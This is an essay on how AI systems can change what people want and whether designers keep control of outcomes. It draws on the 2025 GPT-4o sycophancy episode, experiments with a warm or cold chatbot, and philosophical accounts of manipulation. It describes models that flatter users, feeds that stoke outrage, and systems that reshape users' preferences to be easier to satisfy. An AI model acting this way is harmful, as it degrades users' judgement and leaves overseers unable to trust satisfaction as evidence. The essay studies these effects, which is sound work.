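# Preference manipulation by AI systems and whether designers' intentions still determine outcomes

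## The question and the argument behind it

Companies build chatbots, recommender systems (programs that pick which videos or posts a person sees next) and other artificial intelligence systems to give people what they want, but these systems also affect what people come to want. When a system changes someone's preferences in an illegitimate way, researchers call this preference manipulation, though they disagree about what makes a change illegitimate, and much of the influence may not be manipulation at all. Either way, if a product changes what its users want, and those wants help decide what the company builds next, the designers' original intentions might at some point stop determining how things turn out.

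A company that intends to build a helpful assistant might ask people to rate its answers and train it to produce more of the kind they rate highly. After millions of people have used it for some months, some of them might want slightly more reassurance and less argument than before. These users decide which assistant to pay for, and the company trains the next version on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. That version suits them better and they judge it a success, although nobody at the company decided that people should want more reassurance.

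The training method discussed here is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a language model's answers, and the developer uses their judgements to build a reward function, which gives each answer a numerical score. The developer then adjusts the model over many rounds to make high-scoring answers more likely. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer, or another business building on the developer's model, places before every conversation. It steers the model's behaviour without retraining.

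Both played a part in a real case that follows much of the chain. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its ChatGPT model GPT-4o and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's rules for its models, the Model Spec, discouraged such behaviour, and some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. But trial users liked the update, so OpenAI released it. Within days the company edited the system prompt as a quick fix and then restored the previous version.

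In August, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o altogether when it released GPT-5. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a user who said the old model "wasn't just a tool" but had helped them through anxiety and depression. OpenAI brought it back within days. OpenAI (2026) later wrote that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth "directly shaped" the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. By the time the company announced that it would permanently retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

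This history does not establish whether GPT-4o made its users want warmth or attracted people who already wanted it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on this question from another model, Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers added an adjustable set of numbers to the model's internal activations to make it either colder and more formal or warmer and more relationship-seeking. About 2,000 British adults, randomly assigned to one of five settings, talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At the end, people with the warm settings reported a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future than people with the cold ones, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. In a separate group, a single conversation had no such effect a month later. Over the four weeks,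 the warm versions' lead in how engaging people found them shrank from 11 points to 4.

Using an AI system can therefore change what people want, if modestly. Whether those changes lead people to use it more is less certain. Kirk and colleagues found only a correlation between sadness at the end of the week's conversations and the intention to seek AI companionship, and they did not retrain the model on its altered users. User ratings may not screen out harmful changes, though. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. Replies that took the participant's side in a quarrel left people surer that they were right and less willing to make peace, but participants rated these replies as better than the critical ones and were more inclined to use the AI again.

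### Preferences, attitudes, values

Writers on this subject use the word "preference" for different things. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, count any mental process that brings about a liking or disliking as a preference. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, use the word for four layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values. Narrower terms make the argument easier to test.

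A preference is one person's ranking of options at one time, shown by her choices or by what she says when asked. A commuter who drives this morning when she could have cycled prefers driving to cycling today. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of one object, such as the commuter's dislike of the city's plan to close the high street to cars. A value is a general and fairly stable standard by which a person ranks many kinds of option. If she puts safety before excitement, she will tend to do so when choosing a car, a job or a holiday. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022) makes the same distinction, writing that values go beyond specific actions and situations, while attitudes usually concern specific ones.

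A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have or how they may change. The commuter wishes she enjoyed cycling, but she would still object if an app made her enjoy it through a trick she could not notice. Franklin and colleagues call this second kind of wish, about the method of change, a "preference-change preference."

Most persuasion experiments measure attitudes, often to a single policy. A changed attitude is weaker evidence than a changed value that what people want has changed. Suppose a chatbot tells the commuter that closing the high street would halve the number of accidents, and she comes round to the plan. She already cared about safety, and her attitude changed because she has a new belief about traffic. The chatbot could also change her attitude without telling her anything new, by getting her to think about safety instead of convenience. Schwartz notes that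 an attitude typically bears on several values and depends on the trade-off among them. A changed value would also affect her views on subjects the chatbot never mentioned, such as jobs and holidays.

Values also change slowly, which makes real changes hard to detect in a short experiment. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, a panel study, followed people's value priorities from 2008 to 2020. The average rank correlation between one survey wave and the next, one to three years later, was about 0.53, where 1 would mean that everybody kept the same rank. Over the full twelve years, the correlation was still 0.44. If the changes between waves had accumulated, six steps at 0.53 would have reduced it to about 0.02. Much of the movement between waves must therefore be temporary fluctuation or measurement error around something that lasts. An experiment that reports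 a shift in someone's values after a week has to show that the shift is more than such fluctuation or error.

### The argument in four steps

In the worry about designers' intentions, "designer" means whoever decides on a system's training and instructions, usually a company.

1. AI systems greatly change what many people want.
2. What the designers intended does not fix the direction of the change.
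3. What people come to want decides later outcomes, including how companies retrain the systems.
4. So the designers' original intentions stop determining outcomes.

This is a reconstruction. Different writers defend different steps, and several who accept the premises stop short of the conclusion.

Franklin and colleagues hold a version of step 1, as do Kanwal and Tran. Franklin and colleagues call any attempt to make AI serve human preferences "futile" unless it accounts for AI's power to change them. Kanwal and Tran collect decades of research in which preferences shift with age, hunger, the wording of a question and the act of choosing itself. Their review makes it very plausible that AI systems change preferences, since nearly everything does, but it also means that "greatly" needs a baseline. The system's influence is the difference between how a person's preferences develop with it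 and how they would have developed under some stated alternative, such as using a blander assistant or none. The argument also describes where a process leads, so a small effect measured today neither proves nor refutes step 1 without some assumption about how the effect will grow.

The best-known support for Step 2 comes from work on recommender systems by Micah Carroll and colleagues. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) summarises this work as showing that such systems can gain an incentive to shift users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. The training objective is enough to create this incentive, even if no designer wanted it. Human psychology can also set the direction. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, attachment peaked at a moderately warm setting and fell off at the warmest, a pattern that came from the participants rather than anyone's plan.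 Step 2 could mean only that designers' intentions have not set the direction so far, because designers were focused on something else. It could also mean that designers could not set the direction even if they tried. The conclusion holds permanently only if this second, much stronger claim is true.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models the loop in step 3 mathematically. A system's outputs shape users' preferences, those preferences guide which outputs users keep, and the kept outputs are used to retrain the system. Earlier models of such retraining took the underlying preferences as given. This one makes them endogenous, so the system that is supposed to satisfy the preferences also partly produces them. Step 3 is weakest where it says that what users want "decides" what the next model does, because the company can overrule its users. OpenAI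 did so in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that trial users had liked, but it deferred to its users in August.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues come closest to step 4. They argue that methods of aligning single AI systems with their designers' intentions "are not sufficient" to prevent a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. But they attribute this loss mainly to AI replacing human labour and thinking, which makes institutions need people less, and only partly to changed preferences. Kanwal and Tran, who focus on changed preferences, are more hopeful. They want developers to measure and govern how people's preferences change, which would make little sense if step 4 were unavoidable.

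On the opposite view, AI gives its designers more lasting power than any earlier manufacturer or broadcaster had. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the existing debate often centres on this danger, the concentration of power in a small group of people, and cite the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. Events in 2025 give this view some support. OpenAI rolled out a new manner for its assistant in two days and withdrew it in about one. Kirk and colleagues got different levels of attachment at different settings of their dial, which suggests that a company that looked for such effects could aim at them. A company that could make its users want what it already sells might preserve its original design for a very long time, a form of what the literature calls lock-in.

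Both camps can accept step 1. If AI systems change people's preferences a great deal, designers become either very powerful or subject to the change themselves, depending on whether they can direct it. The camps therefore disagree mostly about the stronger reading of step 2 and about how much discretion the company keeps in step 3.

### What it would mean for intentions to matter

Even someone who grants all three premises should be careful with the conclusion, because people mean at least three things when they say that a designer's intentions still matter. The April 2025 update shows how much these meanings can differ.

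One thing they may mean is that a different intention would have led to a different outcome. In this sense, OpenAI's intentions mattered. The company meant to take more account of user feedback and changed the reward accordingly, and without that decision the model would probably have flattered people less. Steps 1 to 3 do not rule out this kind of influence. A feedback loop that magnifies small early differences would even make the first intentions matter more, although the direction of their effect might be impossible to predict.

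Control, a more demanding idea, means that the designer gets what they intended, roughly in the way they planned. OpenAI fell short of this, since by its own account it had not intended the model to reinforce negative emotions or urge people into rash acts. Control is the more natural target of the four-step argument. Philosophers of action and causation have worked for decades on how to test for control and for difference-making.

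An intention can also supply the standard by which people judge the result. OpenAI called the release a mistake, even though trial users had liked it, because it judged the model by the Model Spec and its testers' misgivings. A standard can remain in use after control is lost. People may still judge a school by its founder's charter, for example, when the school no longer does anything she planned. A standard can also shift while everything seems to go well. If a company measures success by the satisfaction of users whose preferences earlier versions helped to form, the standard changes with those preferences, and each version may meet it.

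Researchers disagree about whether the designer's intention should be the standard. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that preferences shift with time and context, which makes them a poor target for a general-purpose assistant. They propose instead norms suited to the system's social role, such as the ideal of a good assistant, negotiated by everyone with a stake in the matter. Under this proposal, neither the company's original plan nor users' current wishes would ultimately decide how the system should behave.

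Moral responsibility is a separate question. A company can be to blame for an outcome it never intended, for instance because it dismissed a warning. OpenAI came close to admitting this when it wrote that interpreting users' feedback correctly was its own responsibility. A designer's decision can also determine an outcome that no one could have foreseen, in which case blame may be inappropriate.

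## How to judge outcomes when preferences change

A company can ask users whether its AI assistant has turned out well. Their answers are good evidence as long as the assistant hasn't helped form their preferences. If it has, a user may be satisfied because the product is good, or because months of using it have changed her preferences to suit it. Economists argued about this problem long before chatbots existed, mostly in connection with advertising.

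### Wants that producers help to create

In *The Affluent Society*, first published in 1958, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1998) disputed that an economy does better simply by satisfying more wants. He imagined a man whom demons assail every morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. If the demons come from outside, there is every reason to give him the goods. But if he has cultivated the demons himself, and each effort to satisfy them stirs them up further, he might be better off with fewer demons. Galbraith thought affluent societies were in the second position. Producers create wants actively through advertising, and passively when one household's new car makes the neighbours want one. Wants then come to depend on the process that satisfies them, which Galbraith called the dependence effect.

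Galbraith drew a weaker and a stronger conclusion from it. The weaker one is that nobody can assume people are better off at a higher level of production, because the higher level may only bring more wants with it. The stronger one is that goods people would not want without advertising have no urgency, and producing more of them has no benefit.

Friedrich Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, accepted that people learn nearly all their wants, apart from food, shelter and sex, from the society around them, but denied that this makes those wants worthless. He argued that nobody would want novels if nobody had written any, and that his own taste for Jane Austen was not "original" with him. If such wants were worthless, literature would be too, and a teacher who gave her pupils a love of poetry would have done nothing for them.

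The example defeats Galbraith's stronger conclusion but not the weaker one, because people want both the novel and the heavily advertised breakfast cereal, and Hayek offers no other way to tell them apart. His second argument is that no single producer can determine what people want. Each tries to win consumers over, but producers' efforts conflict, consumers can still choose among rival offers, and the example of other consumers influences them more than any one firm does. Hayek conceded that if a producer could determine what people want, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity."

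Given that concession, much depends on how far a single supplier can steer its customers. AI assistants partly fit Hayek's picture, since several companies compete and users' complaints were enough to bring GPT-4o back. They fit it less well when a person talks for months to one assistant that adapts to her, because an advertiser in 1961 had to show everyone the same poster.

### Stable tastes and changing ones

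Galbraith and Hayek both assumed that people's tastes change. Stigler and Becker, in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), proposed doing without that assumption. They suggested that people everywhere want much the same basic things, such as the enjoyment of music or social distinction, and produce these for themselves out of purchased goods, time and skill. On this view, an apparent change of taste is really a change in how much of these inputs a person needs to produce the same result. A man who listens to a lot of good music builds up "consumption capital", the ability to get more enjoyment out of each hour, so he seeks more of that enjoyment even though his tastes are the same. With heroin, each use instead lowers the capacity for later euphoria, and the user may take more and more of the drug while getting less and less out of it.

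They treated advertising the same way, directly opposing Galbraith. Suppose a buyer believes that a £100 necklace gives her one unit of social distinction, so a unit costs her £100. If advertising convinces her that the necklace gives two units, the price of a unit falls to £50. She may now buy the necklace even though she wants distinction exactly as much as before.

If this were right, the problem of judging outcomes would largely disappear, because the same preferences would apply before and after. But Stigler and Becker allow that the buyer may be wrong to believe the price has fallen, in which case her purchase does not show that she is better off. They also defend stable tastes as a useful assumption and admit that it cannot be proved directly. An economist can always preserve the assumption by describing the basic wants abstractly enough. For example, a warm chatbot left some participants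 in Kirk and colleagues' experiment more interested in AI companionship. They may have become better at getting company from a machine, or they may have come to want a kind of company they had not wanted before. The first description makes the change sound like learning to enjoy music, while the second leaves open whether it was good for them.

Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, offers a test that can sometimes distinguish a change in incentives from a change in preferences. If an institution has changed only people's incentives, they will return to their old behaviour when they leave it. If it has changed their preferences, they will also behave differently in unrelated settings. For example, someone who shares information at work because the firm rewards it has responded to an incentive. If she also becomes more open with her neighbours, her preferences have probably changed.

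Bowles collected evidence that markets and other economic institutions shape people's preferences by affecting how they read a situation, which motives they act on, which norms survive, what their daily tasks teach them and how they bring up their children. In one experiment he describes, Paul Breer and Edwin Locke had people carry out different sets of tasks for less than four hours. The participants' attitudes shifted on matters ranging from how to organise a work group to the place of the individual in society, although nobody had raised these subjects. The study was too short to show that the shifts lasted, and Bowles himself wrote that the evidence for few of the effects he lists would convince a confirmed sceptic. In *Economic incentives and social preferences*, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2011) later surveyed 50 experimental studies and found that payments for public-spirited behaviour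 commonly weaken or strengthen people's existing ethical motives.

Bowles contrasts a fruit stall, where buyer and seller hardly know each other, with lasting relationships such as long-term employment, in which one side may have the motive and the means to shape what the other wants. An assistant that someone consults every day resembles the employer more than the fruit stall. Bowles also argues that there is a kind of market failure in how preferences form. My generosity benefits you and my taste for smoking harms you, but no contract between us covers how I acquired either, and nothing ensures that people acquire the preferences that would be best for everyone. Each customer of an AI company may therefore be content with a product that changes her in ways that make life worse for the people around her.

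### Two outcomes and two sets of preferences

An example shows what goes wrong when people's preferences really change. Suppose an assistant could end up often arguing with its users (outcome A) or mostly reassuring them (outcome B). The users score both outcomes twice, first by their initial preferences and then by their preferences after a year of reassurance.

| | A: arguing | B: reassuring |
| --- | --- | --- |
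| Earlier preferences | 8 | 5 |
| Later preferences | 4 | 6 |

A wins by 3 points on the earlier preferences, and B wins by 2 on the later ones. One compromise is to average the scores, but the result depends on how much weight each set of preferences gets. If the earlier preferences have weight *w* and the later ones 1 − *w*, A averages 8*w* + 4(1 − *w*), or 4 + 4*w*, and B averages 5*w* + 6(1 − *w*), or 6 − *w*. A is ahead whenever *w* is above 0.4. With equal weights A wins by 6 to 5.5, but with *w* at 0.3 B wins by 5.7 to 5.2. We can't get the weight from the table, because each row records how good the outcomes are by one set of preferences, and the weight is a judgement about how much that set should count.

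Letting users supply the weight themselves may not settle the question, because their meta-preferences can change along with all their other preferences. For example, they might insist at the start that only their present view should count, then dismiss that view as naive a year later.

Equal weights are neutral only if a point means the same thing in both rows. A person's choices reveal only the order in which she ranks the options and, at best, the relative size of the gaps between them. If we tripled both later scores, to 12 and 18, they would therefore describe the same later preferences, but equal weights would now favour B, by 11.5 to 10.

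It is also possible that users of the arguing assistant would have kept their earlier preferences. Then a survey in either world would find people content with their outcome. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise this sort of difficulty when they write that it is unclear what "alignment" with a person means once her preferences change.

### The fox and the grapes

Galbraith described consumers who want more because producers supply more. The philosopher Jon Elster studied the opposite case, in which people want less because less is within their reach. In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes tells himself that they are sour and stops wanting them. A desire that has adjusted in this way to what is available is called an adaptive preference. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster held that people make this adjustment without being aware of it, and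 that it relieves the discomfort of wanting something they cannot have.

In the essay *Sour grapes* (1982), Elster used the fable of the fox and the grapes to argue against utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most welfare, which he took here to mean the satisfaction of wants. A utilitarian would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, since the fox does not want them. But the fox stopped wanting them only because he expected to go without, so his not wanting them can hardly justify keeping them from him. The preface to a later edition of Elster's book *Sour Grapes* describes the extreme case. If people's preferences adapted without limit, anything we did would satisfy them, so we could not choose between actions by asking which would satisfy them.

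But adapting is often sensible. A runner whose knees give out may take up chess and come to love it. She has not deceived herself, and it is hard to see why her love of chess should count for less than her love of running did. One way to distinguish her from the fox is to ask what each would think of the change if they understood how it came about. She would probably be glad of it, while the fox would have to admit that he judged the grapes without tasting them.

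This test works only if the person's verdict on the change is independent of whatever changed her preferences. An assistant that affects what its users want might also affect how they feel about the change. Counting users' choices does not help either. Nearly all users had moved on from GPT-4o by the time OpenAI retired it, but they may have found the newer models better or just got used to the default.

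### Promises to an earlier self

Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a man who, unlike the fox, foresees that his preferences may change. He is a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife consents to revoke it, and he makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he does lose them, and he asks her to revoke the document.

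Parfit argues that the wife can plausibly think herself still bound by her promise. Ordinarily, the person who received a promise can release the one who made it. A smoker who made a friend promise to withhold cigarettes is one exception, because addiction clouds the smoker's judgement, but the middle-aged Russian's judgement is clear. Parfit explains that people are connected to their pasts by memory, intention and character, and that these connections come in degrees. After a great enough change, it can be natural to speak of an earlier and a later self, much as historians divide one country's past into Anglo-Saxon and Tudor England. The wife can therefore think that she made her promise to the young man, who is no longer there to release her from it.

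If that is right, people's present wishes do not automatically override their earlier ones. Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that Parfit applies his own view to only half of the case. If different selves are like different people, the older man cannot waive a promise made to the young man, but the young man also cannot bind his later self, as he would by signing away land that the older man will inherit. The wife has also lived through the twenty years or so in between, and if they have made her a new self, she never gave the promise. If both of them have changed only in part, she keeps some of her obligation and he keeps some of his right to release her, and Beck sees no way to tell which is greater.

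His first point applies more strongly to an AI system than to a marriage. If designers or early users permanently protected their own preferences in a system, they would be deciding for later people, many of whom would not be later selves of anyone who had agreed to it.

### Choices that change the chooser

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) considers choices in which people, unlike the young Russian, do not understand both of the lives open to them. Paul argues that some experiences are epistemically transformative, meaning that nobody can know what they are like without having them, and that some are also personally transformative, meaning that they change what a person cares about. Her examples include having a first child and becoming a vampire. Someone deciding whether to become a parent cannot simply consult her present preferences, because she does not know what being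 a parent would be like. She also cannot consult the preferences she would have later, because she does not have them yet and may never have them.

She can learn much of what she doesn't know by asking parents how it went and reading surveys of how satisfied people like her turned out to be. This helps less with the change in what she cares about. If every vampire is delighted with the life, that may be only because a bite gives people a vampire's preferences. Similarly, long-term users of an AI companion may give it glowing reviews only because using it changed their preferences.

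*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, draws a different lesson from Paul. It uses her argument against AI systems that hold people to their current values, because such systems could keep people from the experiences through which values change. Preventing all influence would also be a way of deciding what people end up wanting.

The same researchers cite Richard Pettigrew (2019), who argues that a rational person whose values will change should choose according to a weighted aggregation of the values of her past, present and expected future selves. He calls this the Aggregate Utility Solution. It is appealing for decisions such as choosing a career, where someone who consulted only her present values would ignore those of the future self who has to do the job for the next thirty years. It also requires her to state how much weight she gives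 each self.

The rule needs both things that were missing from the table, a set of weights and a common scale. It has a worse problem when an interested party can influence which future selves there will be. Suppose the arguing assistant would leave users as they are, so that their earlier and future selves both score it at 8. The reassuring assistant gets 5 from the earlier selves and 6 from the future selves it would create, so with equal weights it averages 5.5 and loses. Now suppose the company makes its future users so fond of reassurance that they score the reassuring assistant at 12, even on a scale that everyone accepts. Its average rises to 8.5 and it wins, although it is no better by the standards users had at the start.

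### What satisfaction can show

Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, restates the economists' problem for a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can do a large share of economically valuable mental work. Such systems would both respond to people's choices and alter them, through recommendation, persuasion and personalisation. Ruan warns that a system could become very good at satisfying wants that it helps to "induce, intensify, or narrow." Inducing or intensifying wants resembles Galbraith's worry, and narrowing them resembles Elster's. Economists usually infer welfare from what people choose, but in such an economy those choices would not always be independent evidence of welfare.

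Ruan would instead measure how much a system adds to people's lasting capabilities to live well, compared with what would have happened without it. Health, relationships and agency would count, so this standard could pick up harms that satisfied users do not report. But someone has to choose the dimensions, the baseline and the minimum thresholds, and Ruan accepts that these are value judgements that must come before any formula. Bowles raised the same problem in 1998, writing that economists who evaluate preferences must confront the long-standing liberal reluctance to rank some ends above others.

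In the Google DeepMind researchers' mathematical model, a user can be satisfied with an assistant and still benefit little from it. Each simulated user has a personal assistant with its own estimate of her values, and the likelihood that she uses it depends only on how closely that estimate matches the values she holds. Her benefit depends on how well both her values and the assistant's estimate of them suit her circumstances. In the formula for benefit, exp(−β*D*²), *D* is the distance between the values in question and the ones that would suit her best, and β sets how sharply benefit falls as that distance grows. If the assistant's estimate matches her values perfectly but her circumstances have changed, she keeps using the assistant all the time, yet with β at 1 and *D* at 1.5 her benefit is only about a tenth of its maximum. The researchers call this a trust trap. They can tell that she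 is in one only because they specified the best values for each situation in the simulation, and no company has such a list for its real users.

An outcome can therefore satisfy everyone alive even though neither the designers nor the earlier users would have accepted it. Outcome B could be an example. Everyone living under it prefers it to A, but the earlier users ranked it below A, and a company that had set out to build an assistant that challenges people would have to call it a failure.

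Their rejection would not prove that B is bad. Bowles mentions that feminist values spread rapidly as more women took paid work. Many people in earlier generations would have rejected the result, and few people today think they were right. But later generations are not right merely because they come later. Bowles also mentions norms of blood revenge, which can persist in societies that would be better off without them. People may be equally satisfied in both cases, so deciding between the earlier and the later view requires other evidence, such as how the change affected people's health and their dealings with others, and whether they changed their minds because they had learned something or because someone had manipulated them.

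## What makes a change of preference manipulation

One user may come to prefer reassurance after thinking hard about what criticism does for her, and another because a chatbot has worn down her judgement. Both would give the same answers in a satisfaction survey, but the chatbot seems to have wronged only the second user. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to explain what makes this wrong, and four cases help to compare their answers.

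- A teacher reads poems with her class, explains what she admires in them and invites her pupils to disagree. By the summer, several of them love poetry.
- A man who has become afraid of company asks a therapy chatbot to help him want to see people again. The chatbot explains its plan, he agrees to it, and he works through harder and harder exercises until the fear fades.
- A company trains a video feed to keep people watching. Angry people watch for longer, so the feed shows one woman more and more posts that make her angry. After some months she seeks out such posts herself.
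- A company trains an assistant on users' ratings, and the assistant praises every business plan it sees. One user comes to think that his poor plan is excellent and to prefer advisers who praise him.

### Persuasion, coercion, teaching and side effects

The teacher relies largely on rational persuasion, which *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes as changing people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject. Coercion, as *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes it, cuts someone's acceptable choices down to one. A woman who hands her purse to a mugger is reasoning well, and she still wants to keep the purse. Coercion therefore mainly changes what people do, while manipulation interferes with how they decide or what they want.

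Teaching also changes what people want, often on purpose and not only by argument, since students can pick up a teacher's enthusiasm. Carroll and colleagues mention a program that orders maths exercises so that students learn more. The program would be useless if it didn't change what students believe. Some researchers have proposed counting all intentional influence on users as manipulation, as a precaution, but that would include the maths program as well as the outrage feed.

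A system can also change people's preferences as a side effect. A good translation app may make its users less interested in learning French, but it would translate the same way if it had no such effect.

### Four accounts of manipulation

A lot of influence is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, and not all of it is manipulation. We assume for now that the companies behind the feed and the assistant know how their products affect people and want those effects.

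An old idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains why this is hard to turn into a definition. If bypassing reason means that the influence never enters a person's deliberation, as in popular stories about subliminal advertising, hardly anything counts as manipulation. The man with the poor business plan, for example, may deliberate at length about the assistant's praise. If it means any influence other than argument, then graphic warnings about smoking, dressing up for an interview and the therapy chatbot's exercises all count.

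A more promising version requires the influence to make someone reason worse. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as deliberately circumventing a person's capacity to reason or "depreciating" it. The therapy chatbot does neither, because a man who is less afraid can judge invitations on their merits. On this definition, the feed manipulates its users if anger makes them worse judges of politics, and the assistant does if flattery makes them worse judges of business plans.

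Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. An influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. The teacher and the therapy chatbot influence people openly. The feed manipulates the woman as long as she doesn't realise why it shows her what it does. The flattering assistant is harder to classify, since a user may know that it flatters everyone and still enjoy the praise.

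Klenk (2022), in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that knowing about an influence doesn't always stop it. He describes Zaire, an online marketer who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how the targeting works and who profits from it, yet she begins to doubt whether she should remain childless. Klenk also finds it odd that an influence would stop being manipulative once its target sees through it, because the wrong would then depend on how alert the victim was. Zaire's case also counts against requiring only an attempt to hide the influence, since the advertisers' methods and motives are no secret to her.

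*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle 1996) holds that beliefs, desires and emotions should meet certain ideals. Beliefs should be true, for example, and emotions should suit the situation. Manipulating someone means trying to make her fall short of these ideals. This account explains what is wrong with even obvious flattery, which still encourages a false belief. The feed also counts as manipulation if the woman's anger is out of proportion to what the posts report. The therapy chatbot does the opposite, because it tries to bring an excessive fear back into proportion.

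Philosophers who take this approach disagree about whose ideals count. A teacher who passes on a conspiracy theory she sincerely believes doesn't manipulate her pupils if the influencer's own ideals count, but she may if the correct ideals do. Nagging poses a separate problem, because someone can give in to it without believing or feeling anything inappropriate. In 2025 Noggle therefore added that manipulative pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement. That would fit the woman with the feed if she keeps watching after she has decided to go to bed.

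Klenk instead argues that someone manipulates you if he aims to make you do, think or feel something and disregards whether his method shows you any reasons for it. He first called this disregard "carelessness", but in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) he changed the term to "indifference", because manipulators can plan very carefully. The feed and the assistant both meet this definition, but the teacher doesn't, because she chooses her explanations to show her pupils what there is to admire. Klenk also discusses a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because such arguments win elections. He thinks she manipulates them, even though all the beliefs she gives them may be true.

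Under Klenk's definition, the therapy chatbot manipulates the man if it uses its exercises only because they reduce his fear. It doesn't if it uses them so that he can find out for himself that company is harmless, because the exercises then show him a reason for the change. The definition also covers much of what parents do with young children, and Klenk suspects that such manipulation is often permissible.

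| | Worsening someone's reasoning | Hidden influence | Falling short of ideals | Indifference to reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest teacher | No | No | No | No |
| Therapy chatbot | No | No | No | Depends on why it uses the exercises |
| Outrage feed | Yes | Yes, until she understands it | Yes, if the anger is excessive | Yes |
| Flattering assistant | Yes | Only if he doesn't know | Yes | Yes |

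The philosopher Shlomo Cohen, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks that no set of conditions fits every case and that influence can be more or less manipulative. Anne Barnhill recommends asking which feature of an influence is troubling, and worrying less about whether it counts as manipulation. For open flattery, that feature is the false belief it encourages. In the therapy case, it would be any technique the man had not agreed to.

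### Manipulation that nobody intends

The companies may not have intended these effects. OpenAI says it did not mean to build a model that flattered users in April 2025. Most of the definitions above refer to what somebody intends or attempts, and Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, says that on Noggle's account the manipulator influences people's attitudes intentionally. If manipulation requires intention, a feed that nobody designed to enrage people might not manipulate them, however angry it makes them.

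The Stanford Encyclopedia considers an algorithm that tries out variations of a digital platform and keeps the ones that increase purchases or viewing. One could argue that manipulation doesn't require intention, that it does and the algorithm therefore manipulates nobody, or that the algorithm manipulates only in a looser sense. One could also blame a lack of concern, either in how the algorithm works, as Klenk does, or in designers who took too little care.

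Requiring a conscious intention to manipulate seems too strict even for people. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to want someone to do something and to be reckless about how one gets her to do it. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who she thinks neglect her. The presents seem meant to make them feel guilty, though Joan has no such conscious aim. A designer who trains an assistant on ratings and never checks whether it flatters people resembles Baron's reckless manipulator. Her recklessness may make her blameworthy, but we can't tell from it whether the assistant itself manipulates anyone.

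Carroll and colleagues focus on systems whose designers intend no manipulation, and describe them in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its score in training. It has intent, in their sense, if we can understand its behaviour as the result of reasoning or planning how to reach an objective. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.

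Incentive, intent, covertness and harm are each difficult to use in a definition of manipulation. A system may have an incentive to manipulate but never learn to act on it, and an untrained system with random settings could, by a very unlikely coincidence, behave manipulatively without one. Researchers don't agree on how to measure intent, but under a definition that omits it, a feed that once showed an enraging post as a random experiment might count as manipulative. Covertness depends on what the user knows, but it is unclear whether she has to know that a system is operating, how it chooses posts, or how the company trained it. Harm requires a comparison with how the person would otherwise have developed, and that development might itself have made her more extreme.

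Klenk rules out accidents by appealing to function instead of intention. The feed shows the woman outrage because outrage keeps people watching, whether or not anybody intended this. A post that appeared at random has no such explanation. On this view, a system can manipulate people even if nobody at the company intends it to.

Klenk admits that his view might classify too many AI systems as manipulative. A music app that picks songs by how long people listen is also indifferent to whether it shows them reasons, but few people would call it manipulative. One remedy is to add the requirement that the influence makes people reason worse. A well-chosen song doesn't do that, but outrage may, so the outrage feed could still count as manipulating the woman even though nobody intended it.

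### Testing a system for intention

A system might also have intentions, in a sense that doesn't require consciousness. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, proposed roughly that someone intends an outcome if she would have acted differently had her action made no difference to it. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refined this idea for AI systems. On their definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome.

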